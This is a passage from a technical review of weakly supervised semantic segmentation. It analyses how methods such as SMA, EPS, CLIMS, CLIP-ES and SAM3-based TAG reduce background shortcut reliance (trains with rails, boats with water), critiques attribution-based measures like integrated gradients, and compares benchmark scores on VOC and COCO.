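The seeds improved with all four methods, which is better evidence than a single comparison. For AdvCAM and AMN, however, refinement reduced the gain from more than 2 points to half a point. Refinement may already correct many of the same errors as SMA. Kwon and colleagues do not report precision and recall, so we can't tell whether SMA reduced spill into the background or covered more of the object.

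The gains grow again in the last column. For IRN, a 2.3-point improvement in the pseudo-masks becomes a 5.1-point improvement in the final network. A segmentation network can smooth out some errors in its training masks, but a difference this large suggests that something else also changed.

The most likely candidate is the segmentation network. The original IRN paper obtained its 63.5 per cent with DeepLab v2, a standard segmentation network, built on a ResNet-50. Kwon and colleagues name ResNet-50 as their classifier but do not name the network they trained on the finished masks. If they used a deeper network, such as the ResNet-101 common in other work, that would account for part of the 5.1 points.

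Su and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate of that part's size. With a ResNet-50, they raised the score of IRN's pseudo-masks from 65.9 to 67.7 per cent and that of the final network from 63.5 to 65.8. If the same relationship held slightly beyond that range, SMA's masks at 68.6 per cent would produce a final score of about 67, not 68.6. The gain over IRN would then be about 3.5 points. This is only a plausible size for the effect, because it is extrapolated from two measurements.

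The score is also high compared with what the original network can achieve. IRN's segmentation network reached 72.3 per cent on the validation images when trained on human-drawn masks. IRN reached 88 per cent of that score, and SMA would have reached 95 per cent of it if it used the same network.

On MS COCO, SMA raised AMN's final score from 44.7 to 45.9 per cent. This 1.2-point gain is close to the 1.4 points for AMN on VOC and shows that the method can also work with 80 object classes. Other comparisons in the same table are less useful. It lists plain IRN at 41.4 per cent and CDA at 33.7, but Su and colleagues got the 33.7 by adding CDA to a version of IRN that scored 32.6. The two IRN scores must differ because of the network or the training procedure.

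### Usual and unusual backgrounds

Kwon and colleagues also measured their maps separately on bias-aligned and bias-conflicting images of five classes. They counted an image as bias-aligned if it contained the most common background for its class, and as bias-conflicting if it contained none of the three most common ones. For aeroplanes, those three are sky, buildings and grass, so an image of an aeroplane with a building but no sky belongs to neither group.

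The next table gives both sets of mIoU scores in per cent, for IRN without and with SMA, and the difference between them.

| Class and usual background | Bias-aligned | Bias-conflicting | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane, sky | 83.72 / 87.34 | 56.45 / 57.83 | 27.27 / 29.51 |
| Sheep, grass | 85.95 / 86.10 | 61.38 / 63.26 | 24.57 / 22.84 |
| Cow, grass | 86.24 / 87.79 | 60.15 / 62.36 | 26.09 / 25.43 |
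| Boat, water | 75.05 / 76.36 | 59.62 / 63.33 | 15.43 / 13.03 |
| Train, track | 68.83 / 71.69 | 53.66 / 58.82 | 15.17 / 12.87 |
| Mean | 79.96 / 81.86 | 58.25 / 61.12 | 21.71 / 20.74 |

(These scores are far above the 48.3 per cent average for IRN's seeds. Perhaps they come from refined masks, or from a mean over only the object class and the background.)

SMA improved every score, and in four of the five classes the gain was larger on unusual backgrounds. Trains gained 5.2 points without their common backgrounds and 2.9 with track, as we would expect if the classifier relied less on rails. But the average gap between common and unusual backgrounds narrowed by only about 1 point from 21.7, and for aeroplanes it widened by 2.2, so most of the improvement was common to both groups.

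The gap may change little even if SMA removes the shortcut, because the groups contain different photographs and the unusual ones may be harder to segment for reasons unrelated to a learned association. Clear sky has a uniform colour, so an aeroplane's edge is easy to find against it. A photograph without sky, buildings or grass might show an aeroplane inside a crowded hangar, or only part of an aeroplane.

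Object size could have a similar effect. If a mask extends 5 pixels too far on every side of a square object, an object 100 pixels wide gets an IoU of 10,000/12,100, or 83 per cent. An object 30 pixels wide gets 900/1,600, or 56 per cent. These happen to be close to IRN's two scores for aeroplanes, although both masks have the same error at the edges and no shortcut is involved. Kwon and colleagues do not report object sizes for the two groups.

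Testing the same images with a network trained on human-drawn masks would give some idea of how much harder the unusual ones are. Such a network can still depend on context, but it has been trained to leave the background out of its masks. A more direct comparison would paste the same object onto both kinds of background, so that both images have pasted edges, as Xiao and colleagues did for classifiers.

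It is also unclear which images are in the bias-conflicting group. Kwon and colleagues define the co-occurrence ratio as the share of a class's images in which a given background appears, and give 0.11 for trains with track. Taken literally, this means 89 per cent of the train photographs would show no track. The ratios for ground and sky are also 0.11, so at least 67 per cent of train photographs would contain none of the three. By the same calculation, more than half of the images in each of the five classes would be bias-conflicting, although the term is supposed to describe rare combinations.

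Incomplete background annotations could explain the low figures. If Kwon and colleagues assumed that images without a background annotation lacked that background, some of their bias-conflicting photographs would show trains on ordinary track. That would make the two groups more alike and tend to hide a real difference between them.

Or they may have divided by the number of background labels instead of the number of images. If 100 train photographs each had nine background labels, and track was always one of them, its share of the labels would be 100/900, or 0.11. Ground and sky would have the same share if they also appeared every time. In that case, nearly all trains would have a common background, and very few photographs would be left for the bias-conflicting group. That group's score could then depend heavily on two or three unusual images. Kwon and colleagues don't report the counts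 behind the ratios or the number of images in each group, which would be enough to tell these explanations apart.

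## Measuring shortcut use with attribution

Mask quality on usual and unusual backgrounds is indirect evidence about shortcuts, because a mask can be poor for many reasons. Kwon and colleagues therefore also estimated how much of a class score comes from pixels outside the object. They used integrated gradients, an attribution method that divides a network's output among the pixels of an image. SMA did better on this measure than three other augmentation methods, but the strength of this evidence depends on how well the attributions reflect what the classifier uses.

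### Integrated gradients

The gradient of a class score with respect to a pixel is the rate at which the score changes when the pixel changes slightly. This gradient can be zero even for a pixel that matters. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, although the input is the only reason the output is 1.

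Integrated gradients solve this by adding up the gradients along a path from a baseline image $x'$ to the real image $x$. If the baseline is black, the path is a series of copies of the photograph that gradually brighten. The attribution of pixel *i* is

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

where *F* is the output for the class and $\alpha$ is the position along the path. In the example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 on the second half. The average gradient is 0.5, and multiplying it by the change of 2 gives an attribution of 1, as it should. In practice, a program averages the gradients at 20 to 300 points along the path, which Sundararajan and colleagues found accurate to within about 5 per cent.

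The attributions of all pixels add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, the difference between the outputs for the two images. This property is called completeness. If a classifier gives "boat" a score of 0.92 for a photograph and 0.02 for a black image, the attributions add up to 0.90. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that contains no objects and has a score near zero, so that the attributions can be read as shares of the photograph's score. A black image usually meets both conditions.

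A class activation map (CAM) is a simple case of this kind of attribution. The class score is a weighted sum of the last feature maps, so integrated gradients computed on those maps with a zero baseline give each position its CAM value. Computing integrated gradients on pixels instead extends the attribution back through the rest of the network.

Methods that satisfy completeness can still divide the score differently. Suppose a model outputs the smaller of its two inputs, which are 1 and 3, and both have a baseline of zero. Integrated gradients assign the whole output to the first input, while Shapley-Shubik, a method from economics, assigns half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between them somewhat subjective. They argued that integrated gradients are the only method of their type to treat interchangeable inputs equally, but Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four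 Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note that later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and they derive the method from other sets of assumptions. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) considers paths other than the straight line used by integrated gradients. Attributions along these paths also satisfy completeness but can differ from those along the straight line.

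### Two ratios from the same two sums

Kwon and colleagues add up the attributions in the object region $R_o$ and in the background region $R_b$. From the two sums they calculate a shortcut usage ratio (SUR) and a background attribution ratio (BAR):

$$\text{SUR} = \frac{\sum_{i \in R_o} \text{IG}_i}{\sum_{i \in R_b} \text{IG}_i}, \qquad \text{BAR} = \frac{\sum_{i \in R_b} \text{IG}_i}{\sum_{i} \text{IG}_i}$$

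Their text describes the first ratio as background over object, but the formula puts the object on top. Their chart must do the same, because higher values are better there. So a high shortcut usage ratio means less use of the shortcut, despite its name.

If the object has an attribution of 6 and the background 4, the SUR is 6/4 = 1.5 and the BAR is 4/10 = 0.4. When both sums are positive, the second ratio follows from the first:

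$$\text{BAR} = \frac{1}{1 + \text{SUR}}$$

For a single image, the BAR therefore adds no information to the SUR. Averages over many images can disagree, however. Suppose one classifier has foreground and background attributions of 6 and 4 on each of two images, while another has 9 and 1 on the first image and 2 and 8 on the second. The second classifier looks about three times as good by average SUR (4.6 against 1.5) but slightly worse by average BAR (0.45 against 0.40), because a few images with almost no background attribution can dominate the average SUR. If both averages favour the same classifier, it is less likely that a few such images produced the result, but the two averages are still not independent evidence.

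Both ratios can also improve when a classifier draws on more of the object but relies on the background as much as before. For example, if the object's attribution rises from 6 to 8 and the background's stays at 4, the SUR rises to 2 and the BAR falls to 0.33.

An attribution is negative when part of an image lowers the class score. Suppose a boat has an attribution of 6, the water has 5, and a road on the shore has −4. The background sum is only 1, so the SUR is 6 and the BAR is 0.14, although both parts of the background strongly affect the score. In absolute values, the background accounts for 9 of 15, or 60 per cent. If the road had −5 instead, the background sum would be zero and the SUR would be undefined. Kwon and colleagues do not mention taking absolute values or leaving out negative attributions.

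### What the SMA experiment found

Kwon and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on VOC with each of four augmentation methods: Mixup, CutMix, CDA and SMA. They then calculated both ratios, with a black baseline, for images of the five object-background pairs from their mIoU comparison, such as boats with water. SMA had the highest average SUR and the lowest average BAR for all five pairs. The paper reports these results only as charts.

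SMA's five wins out of five are weaker evidence than five independent wins would be, because the same trained classifier produced all five results. If the four methods were equally good and the results independent, the chance of SMA coming first every time would be only about one in a thousand. But a single training run that happened to rely less on the background could have produced all five wins.

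The comparison does not include an ordinary classifier, so it cannot show how much any of the methods reduced background use. It also omits SMA without shuffling. SMA's object aggregator weights some positions more than others, which could raise the object's share of the attribution even if recombining objects and backgrounds had no effect.

### Object size, dark pixels and familiar scenes

In a wide view of a small object, more background is added into the score. In the twelve-cell aeroplane example from the start, with a sky weight of 0.5, the three object cells contributed 19 points and the five sky cells contributed 15. The next table compares this with a wider photograph that has ten more cells of the same sky, using the same classifier.

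| | Original photograph | Wider photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Object attribution | 19 | 19 |
| Background attribution | 15 | 45 |
| SUR | 1.27 | 0.42 |
| BAR | 0.44 | 0.70 |
| Average per background cell ÷ average per object cell | 0.26 | 0.37 |

Dividing by area, as in the last row, reduces the effect of object size but doesn't remove it. All four augmentation methods were tested on the same images, so object size should not favour any of them directly. But it does make the ratios unreliable for comparing aeroplanes with trains, or one dataset with another.

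Brightness matters too, because the formula multiplies the gradients by $x_i - x'_i$. With a black baseline, a black pixel has an attribution of zero however much the classifier depends on it. Suppose a classifier adds up two pixels with equal weight, one on a dark locomotive with a brightness of 0.1 and one in a bright sky with a brightness of 0.9. The attributions are 0.1 and 0.9, so the BAR is 0.9. With a white baseline they are −0.9 and −0.1, and the BAR drops to 0.1. (White would be a bad baseline for this classifier, since it gives a white image a high score. But a real classifier could give low scores to black, white and random noise, and the three baselines could still produce different ratios.)

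The five pairs are all familiar combinations, which are a good place to start because Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, advise testing for a suspected cue with images that contain it. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), for example, a classifier learned to recognise sheep by an artificial patch added to the training images, then mistook sheep without the patch for cows. A saliency map of such a sheep could not reveal the cause, because the patch was not in the image.

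The BAR on familiar scenes needs a comparison, though. If it were 0.4 both for boats on water and for boats elsewhere, it would probably reflect something common to most backgrounds, such as their brightness or size, rather than a learned link with water. Kwon and colleagues had a set of images without the usual backgrounds but report only mIoU for it. They could also have used their background annotations to measure water separately from the rest of the background.

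### An earlier ratio on the same classes

Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015), in *Analyzing Classifiers*, had already measured context use by VOC classifiers with a ratio that allows for area. (Later papers cite this work under its first author's new name, Lapuschkin.) Their attribution method, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), starts with the class score and passes it back through the classifier one layer at a time, dividing it among the inputs of each layer in proportion to their contributions. With $R_p$ as the relevance of pixel *p*, their outside-inside ratio is

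$$\mu = \frac{\text{average of } R_p \text{ outside the object's bounding box}}{\text{average of } R_p \text{ inside the box}}$$

A high value means the model uses more context. For the same attributions and regions, $\mu$ equals 1/SUR times the ratio of object area to background area. Boxes are less exact than masks. For example, the box around a climbing aeroplane includes a lot of sky, which counts as part of the object.

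Bach and colleagues compared a deep network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older type that summarises small patterns from the whole image and scores the summary. The Fisher vector classifier generally used more context than the deep network, especially for boats and aeroplanes. It also used a lot of context for chairs, sofas, dining tables and potted plants, which share indoor settings. It used little for bicycles, cars and motorbikes, perhaps because all three appear on streets, so seeing a street doesn't help distinguish them.

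The Fisher vector classifier and the deep network recognised horses almost equally well, with average precision of 80.5 and 81.6 per cent. But the Fisher vector classifier's map marked a copyright tag in the corner of the horse photographs, while the network's marked the horse. For boats, the scores were 70.9 and 77.2 per cent, and the Fisher vector classifier's map mostly marked the water. Bach and colleagues predicted that this classifier would do much worse on boats out of the water, but they did not test this.

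Aeroplanes and sheep were among the classes for which the deep network used context least, yet IRN's masks for both were much worse on unusual backgrounds. The comparison is loose because the networks and attribution methods differ, but it fits the earlier suspicion that masks are worse on the unusual photographs partly because those photographs are simply harder to segment.

### Testing attribution on known shortcuts

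A high attribution for water is evidence of a shortcut only if the attribution method gives low values to things the classifier ignores. This is hard to check on ordinary photographs, because nobody knows what the classifier ignores. Sundararajan and colleagues relied on mathematical axioms partly because they could not separate an attribution method's mistakes from those of the model it explains. Other researchers have built models whose use of a cue is known.

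Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, pasted ten kinds of object onto ten kinds of scene in every combination. They trained one ResNet-50 to name the object and another to name the scene. Removing the objects lowered the object classifier's accuracy from 91.1 to 9.7 per cent, while the scene classifier's went from 94.0 to 95.5 per cent. A good attribution method should therefore assign much more importance to the object in the object classifier than in the scene classifier. Grad-CAM, which extends class activation maps to other kinds of network, separated the two classifiers better than the other pixel-based methods, including integrated gradients.

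In a second experiment, Yang and Kim varied how much a scene classifier relied on a pasted dog. When dogs appeared only in bamboo forests, removing them lowered accuracy on bamboo forests from 97 to 78 per cent. When dogs appeared in all ten kinds of scene, removing them lowered it only from 95 to 93 per cent. Grad-CAM's attribution to the dog closely followed this change in reliance, but integrated gradients' attribution changed far less. This is worrying for the SMA experiment, which also compares classifiers that may differ in how much they rely on the same cue.

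Yang and Kim then adjusted the pixels of a pasted dog until it had almost no effect on any class score. In more than 80 per cent of images, integrated gradients and most other methods still gave the dog's area much more attribution than they gave the same area in the image without the dog. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM did much better. Yang and Kim suspect that multiplying by the input causes the problem, because it makes anything clearly visible in the image likely to show up in the attribution map.

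However, they kept only positive attributions. If different parts of the dog had attributions of +5 and −5, the dog would stand out on their map but add nothing to a signed sum. The failure therefore may not fully apply to SUR and BAR if those ratios use signed values. They would then have the opposite problem, because the attributions of two backgrounds that affect the score can cancel out.

Adebayo and colleagues tested models with three artificial cues: a text tag, a striped pattern and a blurred background. They added the cue to images of other classes and counted a model as relying on it if more than 85 per cent of the predictions changed to the cue's class. In a normal model, the share was below 10 per cent. They then compared each attribution map with an ideal map that marked only the cue, using a similarity score that is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. The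 table gives the scores of integrated gradients for the text tag.

| Images | Model that relies on the tag | Model that does not |
|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Knee X-rays | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Dog photographs | 0.79 | 0.77 |

On dog photographs, the map marked the tag about equally strongly whether or not the model used it. Multiplying by the input cannot be the only reason, because plain gradients, which leave out that step, scored 0.71 and 0.76. None of the methods reliably revealed that a model depended on the blurred background.

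Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to judge whether a dog classifier was fit for use, using various explanations. Participants not warned about possible false cues did not clearly reject the faulty models with any of the explanations. Those who were warned clearly rejected them only with TCAV, which tests for concepts the user names in advance. The study used a smoothed version of plain gradients, not integrated gradients. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), by contrast, argues that some explanations may reveal unknown cues.

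Kwon and colleagues had an advantage over these participants because they knew which backgrounds to look for, and water and rails are easier to see than a slight blur. The false alarms are a more serious problem for their measures. *Feature salience* (2026) argues that integrated gradients and several similar methods respond to how conspicuous a feature is, not to how much it helps with the task. It questions the usual conclusion from the horse photographs, that a marked copyright tag shows the method can reveal a shortcut. Bach and colleagues found that the map changed completely once they removed the tag, but any map that marks a tag must change when the tag is gone. A large fall in the score for "horse" would be better evidence of a shortcut.

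An attribution measure can be tested on classifiers that rely on a shortcut to different degrees. *Hide and Seek* (2026) did this for a method that assigns attributions to concepts instead of pixels. As classifiers relied more on an injected shortcut, their accuracy on clean images and the attribution to real concepts both fell, with a correlation between the two of 0.85 on faces and 0.82 on COCO scenes. None of three versions of a competing method passed the test on both datasets. The BAR could be tested similarly on Waterbirds classifiers trained with 50, 80, 95 and 100 per cent matched birds. If the BAR works, it should rise as accuracy on mismatched birds falls.

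Recent studies also make these comparisons more carefully. *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification* (2026) calculates a background fraction similar to the BAR, using two attribution methods and several training runs. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) ranks image regions by attribution, compares the rankings between models and tests the differences statistically over a whole dataset. These precautions make a result less likely to depend on one training run or one attribution method, but they do not protect against an error that all the methods share.

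### Changing the background instead

A more direct test is to alter the background and see what happens to the prediction. Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, added random noise either to the object or to the background. Their dataset, RIVAL10, has about 26,000 ImageNet photographs in ten classes, with a mask for each object. If $a_{\text{fg}}$ is the accuracy with noise on the object and $a_{\text{bg}}$ the accuracy with noise on the background, the relative foreground sensitivity is

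$$\text{RFS} = \frac{a_{\text{bg}} - a_{\text{fg}}}{2 \min(\bar{a},\, 1 - \bar{a})}$$

where $\bar{a}$ is the average of the two accuracies. The denominator is the largest gap possible with that average. If accuracy is 80 per cent with a noisy background and 60 per cent with a noisy object, the average is 70 per cent and the RFS is 0.2/0.6 = 0.33. The same 20-point gap around an average of 50 per cent gives only 0.2. Positive values mean that noise on the object does more harm.

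Most backgrounds are larger than the object and so receive more noise in total. Moayeri and colleagues therefore repeated the test with equal total noise on each and found similar results. On average, models were more sensitive to noise on the object, but for ships, noise on the background often did more harm. Adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist small changes designed to fool it, made ResNets rely relatively more on the background. These networks also lost a lot of accuracy when the background was replaced with grey, so the evidence for this reliance does not come from the noise tests alone.

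Moayeri and colleagues also measured how well Grad-CAM maps overlapped with the objects. The overlap was similar across models whose foreground sensitivity differed widely, so a measure based on such maps would have missed most of that difference.

Noise can lower a score simply because the network has never seen an image like the altered one, as Sundararajan and colleagues pointed out in 2017. Weak noise also leaves the water recognisable. Pasting the object onto another background removes the water but adds the edges and unfamiliar combinations discussed earlier. Suitable pasted backgrounds also did not clearly help in Li's experiment, where no combination in the first set of photographs reliably raised accuracy by more than one point over plain grey.

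Even a perfectly accurate attribution could not replace such tests, because it does not show how the classifier combines the object and background. Suppose *t* is 1 if a train is visible and 0 if not, and *r* is defined the same way for rails. The table gives three invented classifiers and their integrated gradients for a photograph of a train on rails, with a baseline of *t* = *r* = 0.

| Score for "train" | Attribution to train / rails | Score for train without rails | Score for rails without train |
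|---|---|---|---|
| min(1, *t* + *r*): either is enough | 0.5 / 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| ½*t* + ½*r*: each adds half | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| *t* × *r*: both are needed | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

All three classifiers have a BAR of 0.5, but the first recognises a train anywhere and the last recognises it only on rails. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not address interactions of this kind. Altering only the background would also be misleading, because the first classifier would pass that test and still label empty rails "train". Finding this fault requires removing the train as well.

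Recent work increasingly combines the two approaches. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) uses attribution to find regions that may contain shortcuts, then alters those regions to see whether the model's performance changes. *Saliency-R1* (2026) trains an image-and-text model to base its answers on relevant regions, then tests it by adding noise to the foreground or background. The trained model lost more accuracy than the original when the noise was on the foreground and less when it was on the background.

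The four classifiers in the SMA experiment could be tested in the same way, because VOC has masks for many of its images. For each photograph of a train on track, one copy would keep the train and replace the surroundings, and another would keep the track and fill in the train. If SMA reduces the shortcut, its score for "train" should fall less than CDA's on the first copy and more on the second.

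## Adding saliency, text and foundation models

Context Decoupling Augmentation and SMA rearrange what is already in the training images, so they add no new evidence about which pixels are background. Other methods get that evidence from models trained on different data, such as saliency detectors, image-text models and general-purpose segmentation models. These methods now score well above the 70.9 per cent that SMA reached on VOC, but much of their information about outlines and backgrounds does not come from image labels.

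### Saliency maps

A saliency map marks the parts of a picture that stand out, without naming them. Rails and water usually don't stand out, so the map can help to separate them from trains and boats. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Railroad is not a Train*, built this idea into a method called EPS. (They are neither the team behind W-OoD nor the one that swapped the features of digits and faces.)

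EPS gives the classifier one extra activation map, for the background. It merges the maps of the labelled objects into a foreground map $M_{\text{fg}}$ and combines this with the background map $M_{\text{bg}}$ to estimate the saliency of each pixel:

$$\hat{M}_s = 0.5\,M_{\text{fg}} + 0.5\,(1 - M_{\text{bg}})$$

Training minimises the squared difference between this estimate and the detector's saliency map, together with the usual classification loss. Suppose a rail pixel has a value of 0.8 in the train map and 0.2 in the background map, and the detector gives it a saliency of 0. The estimate is 0.8, so the squared difference is 0.64. If the train value falls to 0.1 and the background value rises to 0.9, the estimate falls to 0.1 and the squared difference to 0.01.

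Lee and colleagues measured the effect on three pairs of objects and backgrounds in VOC. For each pair, they report the object's IoU and a confusion ratio, the number of background pixels marked as the object divided by the number of correctly marked object pixels. The next table gives errors per 100 correctly marked pixels. The total includes missed parts of the object and can be calculated from the IoU if both measures come from the same images.

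| Object and background | Background marked as object, CAM / EPS | All wrong or missed pixels, CAM / EPS | IoU (%), CAM / EPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boat, water | 74 / 10 | 202 / 82 | 33.1 / 55.0 |
| Train, railroad | 11 / 2 | 89 / 28 | 52.9 / 78.1 |
| Train, platform | 9 / 1 | 102 / 37 | 49.6 / 73.0 |

EPS removed most of the spill in all three cases. For trains, however, railroad made up only about an eighth of the original errors, so most of the 25-point gain must have come from elsewhere. Better edges are a likely source, since EPS raised a combined measure of edge precision and recall from 27.5 to 65.9 per cent. Water made up a much larger share of the errors for boats. SEAM, which is designed to cover more of the object, marked 113 pixels of water per 100 of boat, even more than the ordinary CAM did.

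The saliency map misses objects that don't stand out, such as small people beside a train, or sofas, chairs and dining tables. If the loss treated these objects as background, the classifier would learn to leave them out. EPS therefore counts an object's map as foreground only if more than 40 per cent of the area it marks is salient. Otherwise it adds the map to the background side of the formula. This rule raised the mIoU of the pseudo-masks from 66.5 to 69.4 per cent, compared with 67.9 per cent when the researchers chose the exempt classes by hand.

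The rule is weak when the spill is severe. If 30 per cent of a boat map lies on the boat and 70 per cent on water, EPS treats it like the map of an overlooked chair. The saliency loss then stops penalising the map for marking water and even discourages marking the boat. Saliency also cannot separate things that both stand out, so it would probably help little with smoke and chimneys.

### Scoring regions with text

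CLIP learned from 400 million pairs of images and texts to measure how well a text matches an image, so it can compare a region with a background term such as "railroad" even though VOC has no such label. In *Cross Language Image Matching for Weakly Supervised Semantic Segmentation*, Xie, Hou and colleagues (2022) introduced CLIMS, which uses CLIP to train the network that produces the activation maps.

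For an image *X* and a train map *P* with values between 0 and 1, multiplying the two keeps the marked region and darkens the rest. With *s* as CLIP's similarity between a region and a text, the loss is

$$-\alpha \log s(XP, \text{train}) - \beta \log\left(1 - s(X(1-P), \text{train})\right) - \gamma \log\left(1 - s(XP, \text{railroad})\right) + \delta\,\text{area}(P)$$

where the Greek letters are weights. The first term rewards a marked region that resembles a train. The second penalises any resemblance to a train in the rest of the image, which encourages the map to cover the whole object. The third penalises a marked region that resembles a railroad, and the last keeps the region small.

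The second term could also cause the map to include rails. If CLIP associates rails with trains, bare rails outside the marked region still resemble "train" a little, and marking them lowers the loss. The results fit this explanation. With only the first two terms, the IoU was 7.1 per cent for boats and 30.7 per cent for trains. Adding the third term raised these scores to 58.2 and 63.9 per cent.

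Those gains are so large partly because Xie and colleagues measured them without the area term, which also limits spill. The background term raised the mean over all 21 classes by 4.1 points without the area term and 3.5 with it. The gains for boats and trains alone would raise that mean by (51.1 + 33.2)/21 = 4.0 points, so without the area term, the background term made almost no net difference to the other classes. Xie and colleagues had defined background texts for only some classes, including boats (such as "river", "sea" and "lake").

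### "Train" against "railroad"

Lin, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *CLIP is Also an Efficient Segmenter*, took the activation maps directly from CLIP without training it further. Their method, CLIP-ES, uses Grad-CAM, which weights each feature map by the average effect of that feature on a class score. (This Lin is not the first author of the COCO paper.)

Ordinary Grad-CAM computes the effect on each class separately. CLIP-ES first turns the scores into shares with a softmax, so a feature that raises one class lowers the others. If $g_k^c$ is the average effect of feature *k* on the score of class *c*, and $s^c$ is the share of that class, the weight becomes

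$$w_k^c = s^c\left(g_k^c - \sum_{c'} s^{c'} g_k^{c'}\right)$$

With two labels, this simplifies to $s^{\text{train}} s^{\text{railroad}} (g_k^{\text{train}} - g_k^{\text{railroad}})$. The map for "train" is the ordinary train map minus the railroad map, multiplied by a constant that cancels when the map is divided by its largest value.

As an invented example, suppose a vehicle feature has an effect of 1 on "train" and 0.2 on "railroad", and a track feature has effects of 0.5 and 1. Subtracting the "railroad" effect from the "train" effect gives 0.8 for the vehicle feature and −0.5 for the track feature.

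| | Locomotive | Wheels on the track | Bare rails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle feature | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| Track feature | 0 | 6 | 10 |
| Map for "train" alone | 10 | 7 | 5 |
| Map for "train" against "railroad" | 8 | 0.2 | 0 (from −5) |

A threshold of 20 per cent keeps all three positions in the first map and only the locomotive in the second. Rails are still evidence for "train" but stronger evidence for "railroad", so the competition between the two labels removes them. It also removes the wheels, where the two features overlap. A later step can restore such parts by using CLIP's attention to spread the label to similar patches.

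Letting the 20 VOC classes compete with one another raised the average score of the unrefined seeds from 49.4 to 53.3 per cent. Adding 25 background words, including "railroad", "water" and "grass", raised it to 58.6. Together, the two changes added 22.8 points for boats and 13.7 for trains. Refining the seeds with attention raised the average to 70.8.

This addresses the identifiability problem described earlier, because CLIP can learn about railroads from captions outside the VOC images. But a background competes only if someone thinks to put it on the word list. The list includes "keyboard" and "helmet", which suggests that its makers had particular VOC classes in mind. The formula also multiplies each competitor's effect by its own share, so "railroad" has little effect in an image where CLIP gives it a share near zero. *Frozen CLIP* (2024), whose method, WeCLIP, uses CLIP as the backbone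 of a segmentation network, reuses the list.

### What general segmenters can and cannot decide

The Segment Anything Model (SAM) outlines whatever lies at a given point or inside a given box. Its boundaries are usually accurate, but as *Emerging Trends in Pseudo-Label Refinement for Weakly Supervised Semantic Segmentation* (2025) notes, its masks have no class labels. A point on the rails produces an accurate mask of the rails, and another method has to decide whether they belong to the train.

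That decision can make a biased seed better or worse. Suppose SAM divides an image into a train and rails, and a refinement method keeps every segment that the seed covers by more than half. If the seed covers 80 per cent of the train and 30 per cent of the rails, the mask contains only the train. If it instead covers 60 per cent of the rails, the mask includes all of the rails too.

Self-supervised features have a similar limit. Networks such as DINO learn from unlabelled images, and the similarity between their patch features can help to group the parts of an object, but it doesn't identify the object's class. *SSR* (2025) therefore combines DINO with CLIP, weighting them 0.6 and 0.4 in one step.

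SAM3, a newer version, accepts a class name as the prompt and estimates whether that class is present. In theory this removes the need for a separate classifier. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *TAG*, tested how well it works on three datasets: ADE20K, which labels whole scenes, Cityscapes, which shows city streets, and iSAID, which contains aerial photographs. In one example, SAM3's mask had an IoU of 93.2 per cent with a cushion, but its label was "pillow". (This is not the Zhu whose zero label for backgrounds SMA adopted.)

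To find out whether wrong class names or wrong outlines mattered more, they corrected each separately. With SAM3's own masks and the correct class names, mIoU on ADE20K rose by 47.2 points. With perfect outlines and SAM3's own class scores, mIoU fell. Most errors on ADE20K were therefore either wrong class names, the kind of error that Achara and colleagues counted as label flips, or whole objects that SAM3 missed.

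TAG freezes SAM3's weights and trains small added modules on image labels. The loss rewards correctly estimating which classes are present and penalises absent classes that score higher than present ones. This raised the mIoU on ADE20K from 37.5 to 52.7 per cent. The modules could also learn from the image labels to treat rails as a sign that a train is present, although the frozen weights should limit the effect on outlines. Running TAG on the photographs of empty track that W-OoD collected would show whether the modules learn this shortcut.

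### Scores as of October 2026

The next table gives the mIoU, in per cent, of selected systems on the VOC and COCO 2014 validation images. All except the frozen SAM3 use the dataset's image labels. Two of the systems, both from 2024, have not been cited yet. S2C transfers SAM's knowledge into activation maps, and a framework by Yang and Gong combines learned CLIP prompts with seeds refined by SAM. Zhu and colleagues list both systems' scores.

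| System | Additional pretrained models | Segmentation backbone | VOC | COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPS (2021) | Saliency detector | ResNet-101 (VGG16 for COCO) | 71.0 | 35.7 |
| CLIP-ES (2022) | CLIP | ResNet-101 | 73.8 | 45.4 |
| WeCLIP (2024) | CLIP | ViT-B/16 | 76.4 | 47.1 |
| S2C (2024) | SAM | WideResNet-38 | 78.2 | 49.8 |
| Yang and Gong (2024) | CLIP and SAM | ResNet-101 | 77.3 | 48.6 |
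| Yang and Gong (2024) | CLIP and SAM | Swin-L | 82.6 | 55.4 |
| *DiCLIP* (2026) | CLIP and Stable Diffusion | CLIP | 78.8 | 48.7 |
| SAM3, frozen (2026) | SAM3 | SAM3 | 83.5 | 63.5 (2017 split) |
| TAG (2026) | SAM3 | SAM3 | 89.5 | 67.6 (2017 split) |

TAG has the highest scores in this selection. Its COCO figures are not directly comparable with the others because it uses the 2017 split, which has more training images and a smaller validation set of 5,000.

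Some differences in score are largely due to the backbone. Replacing ResNet-101 with Swin-L improved Yang and Gong's framework by 5.3 points on VOC and 6.8 on COCO, several times what SMA added to AMN. The segmentation network's pretraining also matters. CLIP-ES reached its 73.8 with a network pretrained on COCO, but only 71.1 with one pretrained on ImageNet.

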